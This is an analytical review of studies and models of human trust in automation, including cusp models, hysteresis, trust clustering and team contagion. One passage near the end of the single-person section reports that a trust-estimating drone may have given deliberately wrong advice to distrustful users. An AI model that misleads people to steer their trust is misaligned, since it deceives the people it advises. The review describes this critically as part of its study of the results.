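A 2022 proposal puts the nonlinearity in the decision to use automation. It groups the influences on trust and reliance identified in a review into effects of the automation, the operator and the environment. These effects serve as control parameters, and changing them can trigger a phase transition between not using the automation and using it. The proposal is partly a response to models that keep gaining parameters. A model with only a few would be easier to apply in real time.

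A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a whole system when some condition passes a critical value. Some phase transitions involve hysteresis. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C and then freeze suddenly, so at −5 °C it may be either liquid or ice. Iron's magnetic transition doesn't involve hysteresis, because iron loses its permanent magnetism when heated past about 770 °C and can become a permanent magnet again when it cools below the same temperature.

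So an abrupt switch to automation would not by itself imply two stable levels. It matters more whether operators switch back at the same reliability at which they switched on. Even if they don't, the two levels may be only in their use of automation, not in their trust, as can happen in Gao and Lee's model.

### The cusp

The standard equation for sudden jumps between two levels is the cusp, which comes from the catastrophe theory that the mathematician René Thom developed. Researchers in many fields have used it to describe behaviour. In the form given in *Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research*, the outcome *Y* changes according to

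d*Y*/d*t* = α + β*Y* − *Y*³

The asymmetry parameter, α, shifts *Y* towards high or low values. The bifurcation parameter, β, determines whether *Y* can have two stable levels. As *Cusp Catastrophe Polynomial Model* explains, the cusp extends the ordinary linear model to include abrupt transitions. The table gives the equilibria for a negative and a positive β, on an arbitrary scale with zero in the middle.

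| α | Only level, β = −3 | Lower level, β = 3 | Ridge, β = 3 | Upper level, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | none | none | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.73 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| −3 | −0.82 | −2.10 | none | none |

With β = −3, *Y* follows α smoothly in both directions. With β = 3, *Y* starts at the upper level and declines slowly as α falls. At α = −2, the upper level disappears and *Y* drops from 1 to −2. If α then rises again, *Y* stays on the lower level until α reaches +2, when *Y* jumps from −1 to 2. Values of *Y* between −1 and 1 are not stable when β = 3.

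For trust, α would depend on factors such as how the machine compares with the person's own skill, and β would depend on how strongly trust and use reinforce each other. The minimal feedback model reduces to a cusp near its bifurcation point, where α is proportional to (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* and β has the same sign as *k*(*A* − *B*) − 4.

Researchers can also test a cusp against data. *Catastrophe Theory Applied to Neuropsychological Data*, which uses it to relate depression to financial capacity in people with cognitive impairment or dementia, credits the method to Cobb. Random noise turns the equation into a prediction about the distribution of *Y*. With suitably scaled noise, the density is proportional to

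exp(α*Y* + ½β*Y*² − ¼*Y*⁴)

With β = 3 and α = 0, this density has two equal peaks about 9.5 times as high as the dip between them. With α = 0.5, the upper peak is more than five times as high as the lower one. A modest change in α can therefore make the lower group small enough to miss in an experiment with thirty people.

No one appears to have fitted the cusp to trust in automation. The closest model is a bifurcation model of trust in a conversational agent, which belongs with the experiments on single users. Trust experiments usually vary the machine's reliability, but that alone would not be enough to fit a cusp. In the minimal feedback model, reliability affects *A*, which appears in both α and β, so its effects on the two would be hard to separate. Experimenters could also vary self-confidence, which affects only α, by making the manual task easier or harder.

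## What do experiments with one person and one system show?

Mengyao Li, Sofia Noejovich, Ernest Cross and John Lee developed the bifurcation model of trust in a conversational agent from an experiment in which 24 people looked after a simulated space station. They published it as *Explaining Trust Divergence* in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting (2023). Other researchers have changed the automation's reliability partway through a session, or sorted people by how their trust changed. Some experiments found that people's trust spread out, some found several types of people, and one found two peaks, but in reaction times rather than in trust.

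### A space station with an unreliable assistant

Li's participants had to stop carbon dioxide from poisoning the station's crew. They had 25 minutes to take the removal system through three events (startup, venting and shutdown). For each event, they chose a procedure for software to carry out, then decided whether it needed to run again. A conversational agent called Bucky gave them advice on both decisions, which they could accept or reject. If they chose the wrong procedure, an error occurred, and they had to stop the procedure by hand and choose another.

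One version of Bucky was always right, and the other was right only 20% of the time. Each participant went through the three events twice with each version. After every event, they talked to Bucky about how it had done and filled in a questionnaire with 12 items, each rated from 1 to 7. The design therefore called for 12 measurements of trust from each person, over about four hours on two days. The participants were mostly in their early twenties and had some technical background.

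Average trust was 5.78 with the reliable Bucky and 4.37 with the unreliable one. The lower average was still above the middle of the scale, even though the unreliable Bucky was wrong four times out of five. The standard deviation rose from 0.86 to 1.44. Some people's trust hardly changed during the experiment, while others' fell sharply when Bucky became unreliable.

Li and colleagues describe high and low groups but report no test for a dip between them, so this result shows only a spread. A mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 1.44 could come from one bell-shaped group, or from two equal groups centred on 3.1 and 5.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. They illustrate the divergence with the three people whose trust varied most and the three whose trust varied least, but any sample has such people. The scale's upper limit also explains some of the difference between the two conditions,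 because ratings that average 5.78 out of 7 have little room to spread upwards.

### The model comparison

Li and colleagues then compared four linear mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each person one or more terms of their own.

| Model | Predictors | RMSE | AIC | BIC | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | personal average only | 0.97 | 671.38 | 681.49 | 0.40 |
| Individual differences | personal average, complacency, propensity to trust | 1.03 | 613.94 | 630.15 | 0.41 |
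| Reliability and exposure | personal average, reliability, exposure | 0.70 | 555.31 | 572.16 | 0.68 |
| Trust dynamics | personal average, reliability, exposure, reliability × exposure, personal response to reliability | 0.48 | 481.13 | 508.09 | 0.84 |

RMSE is the typical error in points of trust. *R*² is the share of the variation in trust that the model accounts for, including the part from the personal terms. AIC and BIC measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better. Complacency and propensity to trust are scores from questionnaires about automation in general.

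The trust dynamics model has the best value in every column. Its equation is

trust = 5.69 − 1.10 *L* + 0.24 *E* − 0.80 *L* × *E* + *u* + *v* × *L* + error

*L* is 0 for the reliable Bucky and 1 for the unreliable one, and *E* is 0 the first time through the three events and 1 the second time. The number *u* is how far a person's trust in the reliable Bucky lies above or below the average, and its standard deviation is 0.77. The number *v* is how much better or worse than average the person's trust holds up when Bucky is unreliable. (Li and colleagues print 4.89 in place of 5.69, but the other coefficients reproduce the average ratings only with a value near 5.7.)

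For someone with *u* = 0 and *v* = 0, trust in the reliable Bucky rises from 5.69 the first time through to 5.93 the second, while trust in the unreliable Bucky falls from 4.59 to 4.03. Two people with *u* = 0 trust the reliable Bucky equally, even if one has *v* = 1 and the other has *v* = −1. But trust in the unreliable Bucky falls from 5.59 to 5.03 for the person with *v* = 1, and from 3.59 to 3.03 for the person with *v* = −1.

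Li and colleagues conclude that trust diverges because of people's dynamic interaction with the automation, and that individual differences alone cannot explain the divergence. They suggest that a small initial difference leads people to focus on either the advantages or the disadvantages of automation, and that a failure can then cause their trust to diverge.

The regressions don't support that conclusion well. In the example, the two people are two points apart both the first and second time through, because the model has no term that would let the gap grow. It also leaves out the person's previous trust and whether they accepted Bucky's advice, so neither can affect what happens next. The word "dynamics" refers to the effect of exposure, which is the same for everyone. The personal response *v*, which accounts for the divergence, is itself a lasting individual difference, though Li and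 colleagues inferred it from the ratings rather than measuring it in advance.

The poor result for the individual differences model is also weak evidence that such differences don't matter. The baseline uses only who gave each rating, yet it accounts for 40% of the variation, so the people clearly did differ. A questionnaire gives one score per person, and the baseline already includes a term for each person's average, so adding the score can hardly raise this kind of *R*², however well the questionnaire predicts trust.

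Li and colleagues also compared the personal terms with the questionnaire scores, which is a fairer test. The *R*² was below 0.01 for complacency and 0.03 for propensity to trust. This is evidence that the two questionnaires predict little, but with only 24 people, the data can't rule out a correlation as high as 0.5 between propensity and trust.

The AIC and BIC of the individual differences model aren't comparable with the others either, because it was fitted to fewer ratings. BIC minus AIC is *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *n* the number of ratings. Solving for *n* with the table's values gives about 189 ratings for the individual differences model and about 215 for the other three, out of a full set of 288. The smaller number of ratings would explain why two predictors with no significant effect seemed to lower the AIC by 57 points while the typical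 error went up.

An experiment with only two levels of reliability also can't locate a bifurcation. If the levels are 100% and 20%, a steady decline in trust between them would produce the same two measurements as a sudden collapse at 60%.

Li and colleagues compare the problem to the old debate about accident proneness. People who have had one accident are more likely to have another, perhaps because the first accident changed something or because they were accident-prone all along. The answer matters for design, because lasting traits would call for careful selection of operators, while effects of experience would call for automation that detects and responds to changes in trust. The experiment leaves both explanations open for trust.

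### The shape of the speech data

In a separate analysis of the same experiment, Li used machine learning to predict trust ratings from what people said to Bucky and how they said it. The best model, a random forest, accounted for 71% of the variation in trust, compared with 26% for a linear model. Positive wording was the strongest sign of high trust. When Li plotted predicted trust against features such as wording and pitch, most of the curves were S-shaped. Li suggests that people may shift suddenly between high and low trust.

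These curves relate speech to trust across many remarks, so they don't show how one person's trust changes over time. Someone's trust could fall by a tenth of a point at every event while their wording turned from mildly positive to mildly negative in one step. Random forests also tend to produce curves of this shape. They average the stepwise predictions of decision trees and can't predict values beyond the range of the data, so their curves flatten at both ends even when the true relationship is a straight line.

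### Why would bad automation divide people more than good?

Because of the hot stove effect, the feedback loop between trust and use should split people mainly when the automation is good. Li's participants instead largely agreed about the Bucky that was always right and disagreed about the one that was usually wrong.

Guo and Yang's tally of successes and failures gives a simple explanation. Suppose two people both give successes a weight of 20, but one gives failures a weight of 5 and the other a weight of 30. If the automation never fails, the failure weights have no effect, and trust approaches 1 for both. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, their trust approaches 0.50 and 0.14. People who differ only in how they react to failures will therefore reach different levels of trust only when the automation fails, and each person still has one stable level of trust.

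Other experiments have found the same pattern. In the memory task of *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, ratings were most spread out for the least reliable aid. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* tracked trust more closely, over ten intersections in a recording of a simulated self-driving car. In the drive it describes in detail, people's ratings varied widely at first. After a run of smooth stops, the ratings were closest together and average trust was highest. When the car braked late at the sixth intersection, trust dropped and the ratings spread out again.

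The narrowing at the start is hard to reconcile with a ridge in the middle of the participants' initial trust levels. With such a ridge, some people's trust should have stayed low despite good performance. But average trust started at about 77 out of 100, so nearly everyone may have begun above any ridge that exists.

### Automation that gets better or worse

If trust has two stable levels, people who lose trust in poor automation may not regain it when the automation improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Participants played geologists who had to decide whether an image made of small squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The squares were split 51 to 49, and each image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its recommendation before each image.

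The first experiment had 98 participants, who did six blocks of 50 trials. For 53 of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, by ten percentage points per block. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew the accuracy might vary from place to place, but not in which direction. They never learned whether the aid or their own answers had been right. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they could trust the system.

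In the falling group, trust first rose slightly, then declined after a delay. In the rising group, trust declined steadily throughout the session and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes.

In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. Its reliability rose to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. People's trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. So an improving aid can gain people's trust, at least if it starts out reliable enough.

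These results are differences between group averages. Rittenberg and colleagues did not test whether individual ratings formed two peaks, so a steady decline in the average could mean that everyone lost some trust or that a few people lost all of it.

### Is this hysteresis?

The experiments show that trust depends on history. People trusted a perfect aid less if it had been poor when they first used it. Strict hysteresis also requires the lower trust to last if the aid stays good. The rising group had only 50 trials with the perfect aid, which may be too few to test this.

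A tally also produces differences that depend on direction, without a second stable level. The table shows what Guo and Yang's model predicts for the two groups if successes have a weight of 20, failures have a weight of 30, and people start without an opinion and see every result.

| Block | Reliability, rising group | Predicted trust | Reliability, falling group | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
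| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.45 | 90% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.55 | 70% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.61 | 60% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 |

At 70% reliability, predicted trust is 0.50 when reliability is rising and 0.79 when it is falling. This gap comes only from the weight of past experience, though it resembles hysteresis. Yu, Conway and colleagues directly observed that people's trust changes more slowly as they become familiar with a system, so we should expect some lag in any experiment where reliability changes late.

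But a lag can't be the whole explanation. The rising group's trust increases from block to block in the tally, while the real participants' trust fell. The participants either didn't notice the improvement or didn't give the system credit for it.

The most likely reason is that they had no feedback. *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, a blog post from the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, suggests that people learned early on to rely on their own judgement and then stopped checking the aid. Without feedback, they had no other way to learn that it was getting better. This resembles the low side of the feedback loop, with attention to the aid playing the role that use of the aid plays there.

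But people might have missed the improvement even if they had kept checking. Someone without feedback can judge the aid only by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a person's own judgments are right on 60% of trials, independently of the aid. An aid that guesses at random will agree with them 50% of the time, and a perfect aid will agree with them 60% of the time. So if the aid goes from guessing to perfect over 300 trials, the person will see agreement rise by only ten percentage points.

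If people judge the aid by agreement, even a first-order linear model can produce the decline. Let trust start at 0.70 and close a fifth of the gap to the current rate of agreement in each block. It falls to 0.60 by the fifth block and stays there in the sixth. (The same settings don't reproduce the falling group's early rise in trust, and the participants saw the aid's advice before the image, so their own judgements were not really independent of it.)

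Reliability had a stronger effect on trust among people who were more confident in their own ability. Judging the aid by how often it agreed with them would also explain this if their confidence was justified, because more accurate people are better placed to notice a change in the aid's reliability. For a person who is right 80% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 80% as the aid improves.

Two more findings count against the simple view that people who distrust the automation ignore it. First, the rising group's answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they must have followed it at least some of the time, even as they said they trusted it less. Second, the people who started at 70% trusted the aid less in their first block than the people who started at 50%, but it was the 70% group whose trust grew. If one threshold of trust decided who recovers, the less trusting group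 should have been more likely to stay at low trust. However, the 70% group had the better aid throughout the early blocks, so this second finding is suggestive at most.

The length and tedium of the task may also have lowered trust. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants in the second experiment did just as many trials and their trust rose. The study is good evidence that a poor start can do lasting damage to trust within a session, but weak evidence that the damage is permanent.

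### Sorting people into types

Several research teams have used clustering, which sorts people into clusters of similar people. The usual method, *k*-means, produces however many clusters the researcher asks for. Clusters, like groups made by splitting people at the median, are therefore evidence of separate peaks only if there are also gaps between them.

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 houses for threats in a simulated town. Before each house, a drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The robot took about ten seconds to deploy, but the simulated soldier lost health if they met a threat without it. After each house, participants rated their trust in the drone.

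Bhat and colleagues clustered people into three types by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and how badly Guo and Yang's model predicted their ratings. The model predicted trust well for "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high, and for "disbelievers", whose trust was low. The trust of the third type, "oscillators", changed rapidly and was hard to predict.

Only two of these types resemble a high and a low group. The oscillators hadn't settled after 100 houses, which is a problem for any theory in which everyone settles at one extreme or the other. The logarithmic scale makes disbelievers stand out, because it treats the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 as equal to the one between 0.4 and 0.8.

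The types differed in traits measured before the experiment. Disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two types, and they were less extraverted than oscillators. Bhat and colleagues tested eight traits, so one might have reached significance by chance, but the difference in expectations (*p* = 0.006) just about survives a correction for this. General propensity to trust automation, which predicted almost nothing in Li's experiment, fell just short of significance here.

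A larger experiment with 130 people found the same three types with automation that was less than 70% reliable. The types differed significantly on seven of 28 dimensions of personal characteristics, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the automation.

Expectations would predict the final level of trust whether people have lasting differences or trust has two stable levels, because in the second case low expectations could start a person on the low side. Extraversion and neuroticism are harder to explain as starting points, though they could affect how people use a rating scale.

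The self-driving car study divided 138 people into two clusters, "confident" and "skeptical". The confident group started with higher trust, lost it more slowly when the car braked late, and trusted the car more during the recovery. Across the sample, trust grew more slowly after a failure than it had at the beginning. The clusters are again types, defined by the whole course of a person's trust, and do not show that trust has two peaks. The participants also saw different drives, in which the car was either 60% or 80% reliable and the weather was clear or foggy, so some of the variation between people came from the automation they saw.

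*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* clustered people by how fast their trust changed, regardless of how much they trusted the system. Its 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots that searched for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported each change in their trust in increments of 5%. Williams and colleagues then fitted the switched linear model to each person and compared how much trust carried over from one step to the next when the robots did worse than expected and when they did better.

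| Group | Share of people | Carry-over, worse than expected | Carry-over, better than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 |

In the pessimistic group, trust covers half the distance to its new level in about 60 steps when things go badly and about 230 when they go well. In the optimistic group, it takes about 170 steps when things go badly and about 24 when they go well. The ambivalent group responds at similar speeds in both cases, as an ordinary linear model would. But this group's sensitivity to performance is still uneven, so Williams and colleagues argue that the switched model is needed here too.

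People the study labels pessimists can still have high trust. In the fitted equations, the pessimistic group's trust reaches a level above 70% when the robots do about as well as expected. The three types found in the study therefore don't directly show whether trust has two peaks, because a workforce made up of all three could have ratings with a single peak.

Williams and colleagues chose three types partly for convenience, because with more than three, some clusters contained only one person. The percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49, so the clustering seems to have left out two of the 51 participants. The optimistic type is based on four people.

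The types may not be very stable either. Williams and colleagues fitted the models to one session and tested them on the next. The largest errors were smaller for the pessimistic and optimistic group models than for the models fitted to individuals. They explain this by suggesting that some people's trust responded differently in the second session, even though only a short rest separated the two. If so, the types partly reflect how a person happened to respond in one session.

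### Two peaks in drivers' reactions

The clearest two peaks are in behaviour, and come from the driving experiment that introduced the phrase "bimodal trust". Twenty-four people took six simulated drives in an automated car that performed reliably. They pressed the brake whenever they thought the car was going too fast and the accelerator whenever they thought it was too slow. The pedals had no effect on the car, and the researchers took less pressing as a sign of more trust. On the final drive, the car failed to stop at a stop sign.

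The drivers' response times fell into two groups. A statistical model with two clusters put 15 drivers in one, all of whom braked before the stop line, and eight in the other, five of whom braked after it. Among those eight, drivers who had pressed the brake less on earlier drives took longer to respond. Late responders had also rated their trust in the reliable car higher than early responders, and the difference was large relative to the spread of the ratings.

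So high trust went with slow reactions, which is the danger of overtrust. But reaction times could have two peaks even if trust ratings had only one. Drivers had two cues that something was wrong. First the car didn't slow down, and then it crossed the line. A driver who missed the first cue would probably react to the second, so a small difference in alertness could delay the reaction by several seconds. The researchers also assigned drivers who never braked the average time of the late responders, which makes the late peak slightly sharper, and with 23 drivers in the analysis, a few data points matter.

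### Could distrust hide the automation's performance?

The feedback loop works only if people who distrust the automation see less of what it can do. In most of these experiments, they saw as much as people who trusted it. Bucky gave its recommendations whether or not anyone followed them. The people who watched the self-driving car could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over, but the recording kept playing. The drivers in the simulator couldn't switch off their car's automation, and Bhat's participants found out whether each house contained a threat no matter which option they chose.

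People's trust still differed widely in these experiments, and not because some people had cut themselves off from the evidence. This favours the view that people respond differently to the same failures. We can infer little from this about automation that people can switch off, such as the controllers in the juice plant, where the loop could widen existing differences.

The drone in Bhat's experiment may have created a feedback loop of its own. It estimated each person's trust and chose its recommendations on the assumption that a distrustful person would tend to do the opposite of what it advised. For someone with very low trust, its best strategy could therefore be to recommend the wrong option. Its programming also rewarded it for gaining trust, which discouraged this strategy, but that reward grew weaker as the mission went on. Disbelievers may therefore have received worse advice than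 everyone else, which would have given them a good reason to remain distrustful.

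## Do teams drift to high or low trust?

Someone who works alone with an automated system can judge it only from their own experience. Members of a team also hear about each other's experience, take turns with the system and see whether their colleagues use it. If these influences make teammates agree, but different teams agree on different opinions, some whole teams will trust the automation and others won't. Theories of trust rarely cover this. The model of relational trust in the National Academies report describes two agents and leaves out larger groups and how distrust might spread by reputation.

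### What teammates change

Teammates who share their experiences can judge an automated aid on more trials than any of them has seen alone. Suppose the aid succeeds on 80% of trials and four teammates try it ten times each. Each has a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer successes, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. If they pool their records, the unlucky member can judge the aid on forty trials, and the typical error in the estimate of its reliability falls from 13 percentage points to 6. But if all four watched the same failure and told each other about it, a careless listener could count it four times.

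Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, describes a mathematical model by Guo and colleagues of teams with several people and several robots. In that model, trust in a robot depends on both direct and indirect experience of it. Teammates may also interpret events together. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* reports that groups riding in an automated Tesla made sense of the car's behaviour and judged its risks partly as a group.

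In the minimal model of the loop between trust and use, a person's trust can settle near 0.88 or near 0.12, because distrust keeps some people from using a good machine. A strict rota removes the choice of whether to use it. If two people must each use the automation on every other occasion, and neither sees the other's results, both settle at 0.5 whatever their initial trust. If each also watches the other's turns, both reach 0.9. Many teams are less strict and let a willing colleague take over someone's turn. The more trusting person then gets the less trusting one's practice too, and the gap in trust between them widens unless the less trusting person watches.

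People may also copy what their colleagues do, whatever they think of the machine. A sceptic who joins a crew that always uses the controller will probably use it too and learn how well it works, while an enthusiast who joins a crew that never uses it doesn't get that experience. Each newcomer's trust may therefore move towards the crew's even if nobody discusses it.

### Divergence within teams and between them

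Talking brings people's trust closer together, but they may still disagree. Each day, the earlier sceptic and enthusiast close a fifth of the gap to their personal levels of 3 and 8. If they also talk every day, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the other's trust, the sceptic settles at 4.25 and the enthusiast at 6.75. Talking halves the lasting difference between them, from 5 points to 2.5.

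If trust has two stable levels, talking can bring teammates who differ in trust to the same level, while leaving some teams high and others low. We can extend the minimal model to show this by giving each person a teammate, whose current trust makes up a share *w* of that person's input. The rest still comes from the person's own experience. No one has fitted this extension to data either. The table shows the trust levels that two teams of two people reach, without noise, when everyone uses an equally good machine.

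| Weight on teammate's trust, *w* | Team 1, starting at 0.8 and 0.4 | Team 2, starting at 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.79 and 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

With *w* = 0.1, both teams end up with one trusting member and one distrustful one. With *w* = 0.3, teammates influence each other too much to stay apart. Both members of team 1, whose average starts above 0.5, end up trusting, and both members of team 2 end up distrustful. The outcome changes at a *w* of about 0.23. Every row has two trusting people and two distrustful ones, so an analyst who ignored the teams would find much the same split each time.

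More talking doesn't remove the lower level of trust. Once teammates agree, they have nothing to learn from each other's opinions, so a team can agree at the same trust levels where one person alone can settle.

Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that researchers should look at how much trust differs among a team's members (its dispersion) as well as the average. They expect teams with high dispersion to find it harder to agree on whether to follow an AI system's advice. That is plausible, but low dispersion can also be a bad sign. For example, the two members of team 2 in the bottom row of the table agree perfectly but are both wrong about the machine.

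### Renata and Lee's simulated teams

Renata and Lee simulated how trust develops in teams over time. Their 2026 model is agent-based, meaning it follows each simulated person separately. It is also discrete-event, meaning time jumps from one event to the next, and chance influences what happens. Earlier models considered only a person's past interactions with the automation, while theirs also includes team conversations and turn-taking.

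They were considering long missions, such as deep space exploration. Researchers usually assume that trust in a team converges, but their studies typically last hours or days. Trust within a crew has far more time to diverge on a long mission.

In the simulation, teammates' trust did not converge. Renata and Lee report that this is consistent with data from human participants, and conclude that trust can diverge within and between teams. The abstract does not give the model's rules or the size of the human sample, and it mentions no test for two peaks.

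Failure to converge is weak evidence for two stable levels, because the sceptic and the enthusiast in the linear example don't converge either. Stronger evidence would be the same simulated team, with the same members, ending at high trust in some runs and low trust in others, with few runs in between. Renata and Lee describe the behaviour as depending on small disturbances, so a team model can behave this way, but that doesn't show how often real crews do.

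### Two people and an unreliable pilot

In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Demir, McNeese and colleagues studied 22 teams of two people who believed they were working with an autonomous pilot. On each team, a navigator and a photographer exchanged text messages with the pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter who followed a script and used a restricted vocabulary.

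Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, a week or two apart. Every mission after the first included one display failure and one failure by the pilot, who gave wrong information or did the wrong thing. The last mission also included a simulated cyber-attack. After each session, the 44 participants filled in a 25-item questionnaire.

Average trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions. Recovery from the pilot's failures was best at moderate trust, so very high and very low trust both seem to have hurt recovery, but trust accounted for only 12% of the variation in it.

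Demir and colleagues did not test for two peaks. Their analysis also treated the ratings of two teammates as independent, so it couldn't reveal whether teams split into high and low trust. Navigators and photographers had similar trust on average, but teammates could still have disagreed. If the navigator had high trust and the photographer low trust in half of the teams, and the reverse were true in the other half, the two roles would have the same average even though teammates disagreed in every team.

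A count of teams whose members agree would need to be compared with the number expected by chance. If half of the participants trusted the pilot and half didn't, random pairing would produce agreement in about 11 of the 22 teams. At least 16 teams would have to agree for the probability of that much agreement by chance to be below 5%.

Trust was higher in teams whose members' messaging was more closely coupled. It was lowest in teams whose messaging was moderately predictable and higher at either extreme. This U-shaped curve shows how trust varied with predictability and doesn't imply that the trust ratings themselves had two peaks. Coupling, predictability and related measures accounted for 16% of the variation in trust. The communication may have built trust, or people who trusted the pilot may have communicated with it more.

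*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. It compares low-, medium- and high-performing teams. The low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than the others did, and trust fell over time in all three groups.

Sorting teams by performance, like splitting ratings at the median, can't show that trust has two peaks. It also doesn't show that distrust made teams perform badly, because participants saw their scores next to the average of earlier teams after every mission, and a bad score may have lowered their trust. Low- and medium-performing teams also trusted their human members less, as one would expect if bad scores made people doubt everyone involved. In an earlier study by Grimm and colleagues, which Demir and colleagues cite, trust instead fell over time in high-performing teams and stayed fairly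 constant in low-performing ones.

Schaefer and co-authors report on a 2020 Army field exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in a crewed vehicle worked with an armed uncrewed one. The crews often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, but trust across crew members was relatively low to moderate, and soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand. Low trust and manual control also go together in the feedback loop. But low to moderate trust isn't extreme, and soldiers may have had other reasons to prefer manual control, such as habit or the danger of live fire.

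### How trust spreads between people

Trust in automation can spread from one person to another. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs, some with a friend and some with a stranger. Over 15 sessions, each pair looked for threats with two drones that differed in reliability. The drones made suggestions, and the people made the final decisions. Participants then rated their trust in the drones they had experienced directly and those they had experienced indirectly. Trust spread in both kinds of pairs. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but this made no significant difference to how much their trust in the drones spread.

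That is surprising if people adopt the opinions of those they trust. *You, Me, and the AI* proposes that a colleague's view of an AI teammate influences people only to the extent that they trust the colleague. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. They found that a trustworthy person could make both trust and distrust spread more readily.

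These findings may be compatible, because a friend isn't necessarily a good judge of drones. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest difference, since its 64 participants formed only 32 pairs.

Teammates can also agree because they saw the same failures. To separate this from contagion, an experimenter has to control what one teammate says. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), each of 42 participants worked with an AI and a confederate trained to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. The researchers looked for signs of contagion in the participants' choice of words. The same design could test for lasting divergence if participants kept working with the AI after the confederate left.

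Distrust of an AI may spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Duan and others found this pattern in a laboratory experiment in which 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions in pairs of linked teams. Each team had two humans and an AI. Within a team, people formed their opinions by interacting directly with the AI, while opinions that passed between teams were more vulnerable to distrustful word of mouth.

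Such an asymmetry could strongly affect where teams end up. Suppose 30% of people start as sceptics and the rest as enthusiasts, and they form teams of four at random. About 76% of the teams will contain at least one sceptic. If one sceptic is enough to win over the others, all of those teams will end up distrustful, although most people started out trusting. If instead one enthusiast is enough, because the others watch the automation work, 99% of the same teams will end up trusting it. Real influence is surely weaker than in either case, but the comparison shows how much the outcome can depend on whether teammates learn from results or from talk.

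The contagion experiments mainly measure how much trust or distrust spreads on average, which can't show whether teams form two groups. The easier spread of distrust doesn't require two stable levels of trust, and neither does negativity bias.

### A simulation with additive effects

Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams seems at first to contradict the idea that feedback drives some teams to high trust and others to low trust. It tracks trust, workload and performance in teams of 2 to 10 agents. Kalluri varied the robots' reliability and transparency and the amount of communication and collaboration. The separate effects of these four factors accounted for 45.4% of the variation in trust, and interactions between them accounted for only about 2%.

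Effects are additive if the benefit of one improvement doesn't depend on the others. But an analysis of averages can find additive effects even when every team is at one extreme or the other. Suppose half of the teams end with a trust of 0.88 and half with 0.12, for an average of 0.50. More reliable robots move 10% of all teams from 0.12 to 0.88, and so does more transparency. Either improvement alone raises the average to 0.58, and both together raise it to 0.65. The effects are additive, even though each team's trust is still either 0.12 or 0.88.

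A split of this kind would appear in the variation that the factors don't explain, which is more than half of the total in Kalluri's simulation. That variation could come from differences between the simulated people, from chance, or from feedback that amplifies small differences. The interactions between factors are small, but that doesn't rule out a split. A histogram of trust for many teams under identical conditions would help show whether the outcomes cluster.

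Kalluri checked the simulation against a meta-analysis of experiments on trust in robots. The simulation reproduced the order of the effects well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but only four of the eight effect sizes fell within the published ranges. It also did not reproduce the usual negativity bias. Losses of trust were about 1.5 times as large as gains in the meta-analysis, but only 0.07 to 0.55 times as large in Kalluri's scenarios. Kalluri attributes this to the simulation's mechanisms for repairing trust. Strong repair would also tend to bring teams back from low trust, so the simulation may understate how often real teams get stuck there.

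In one scenario, teams with an unreliable robot reached the highest trust, 73.2, with a task success rate of only 33.4%. Trust was lowest, at 38.2, in a scenario designed to show recovery, which also had the highest productivity. The simulation can produce both overtrust and distrust, but these are averages for teams under different conditions, so they don't show that the same conditions can lead to either outcome.

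### Shared displays and debriefs

Renata and Lee suggest that teams could keep trust in line with what the automation can do by sharing a display of feedback about it or by holding structured debriefs.

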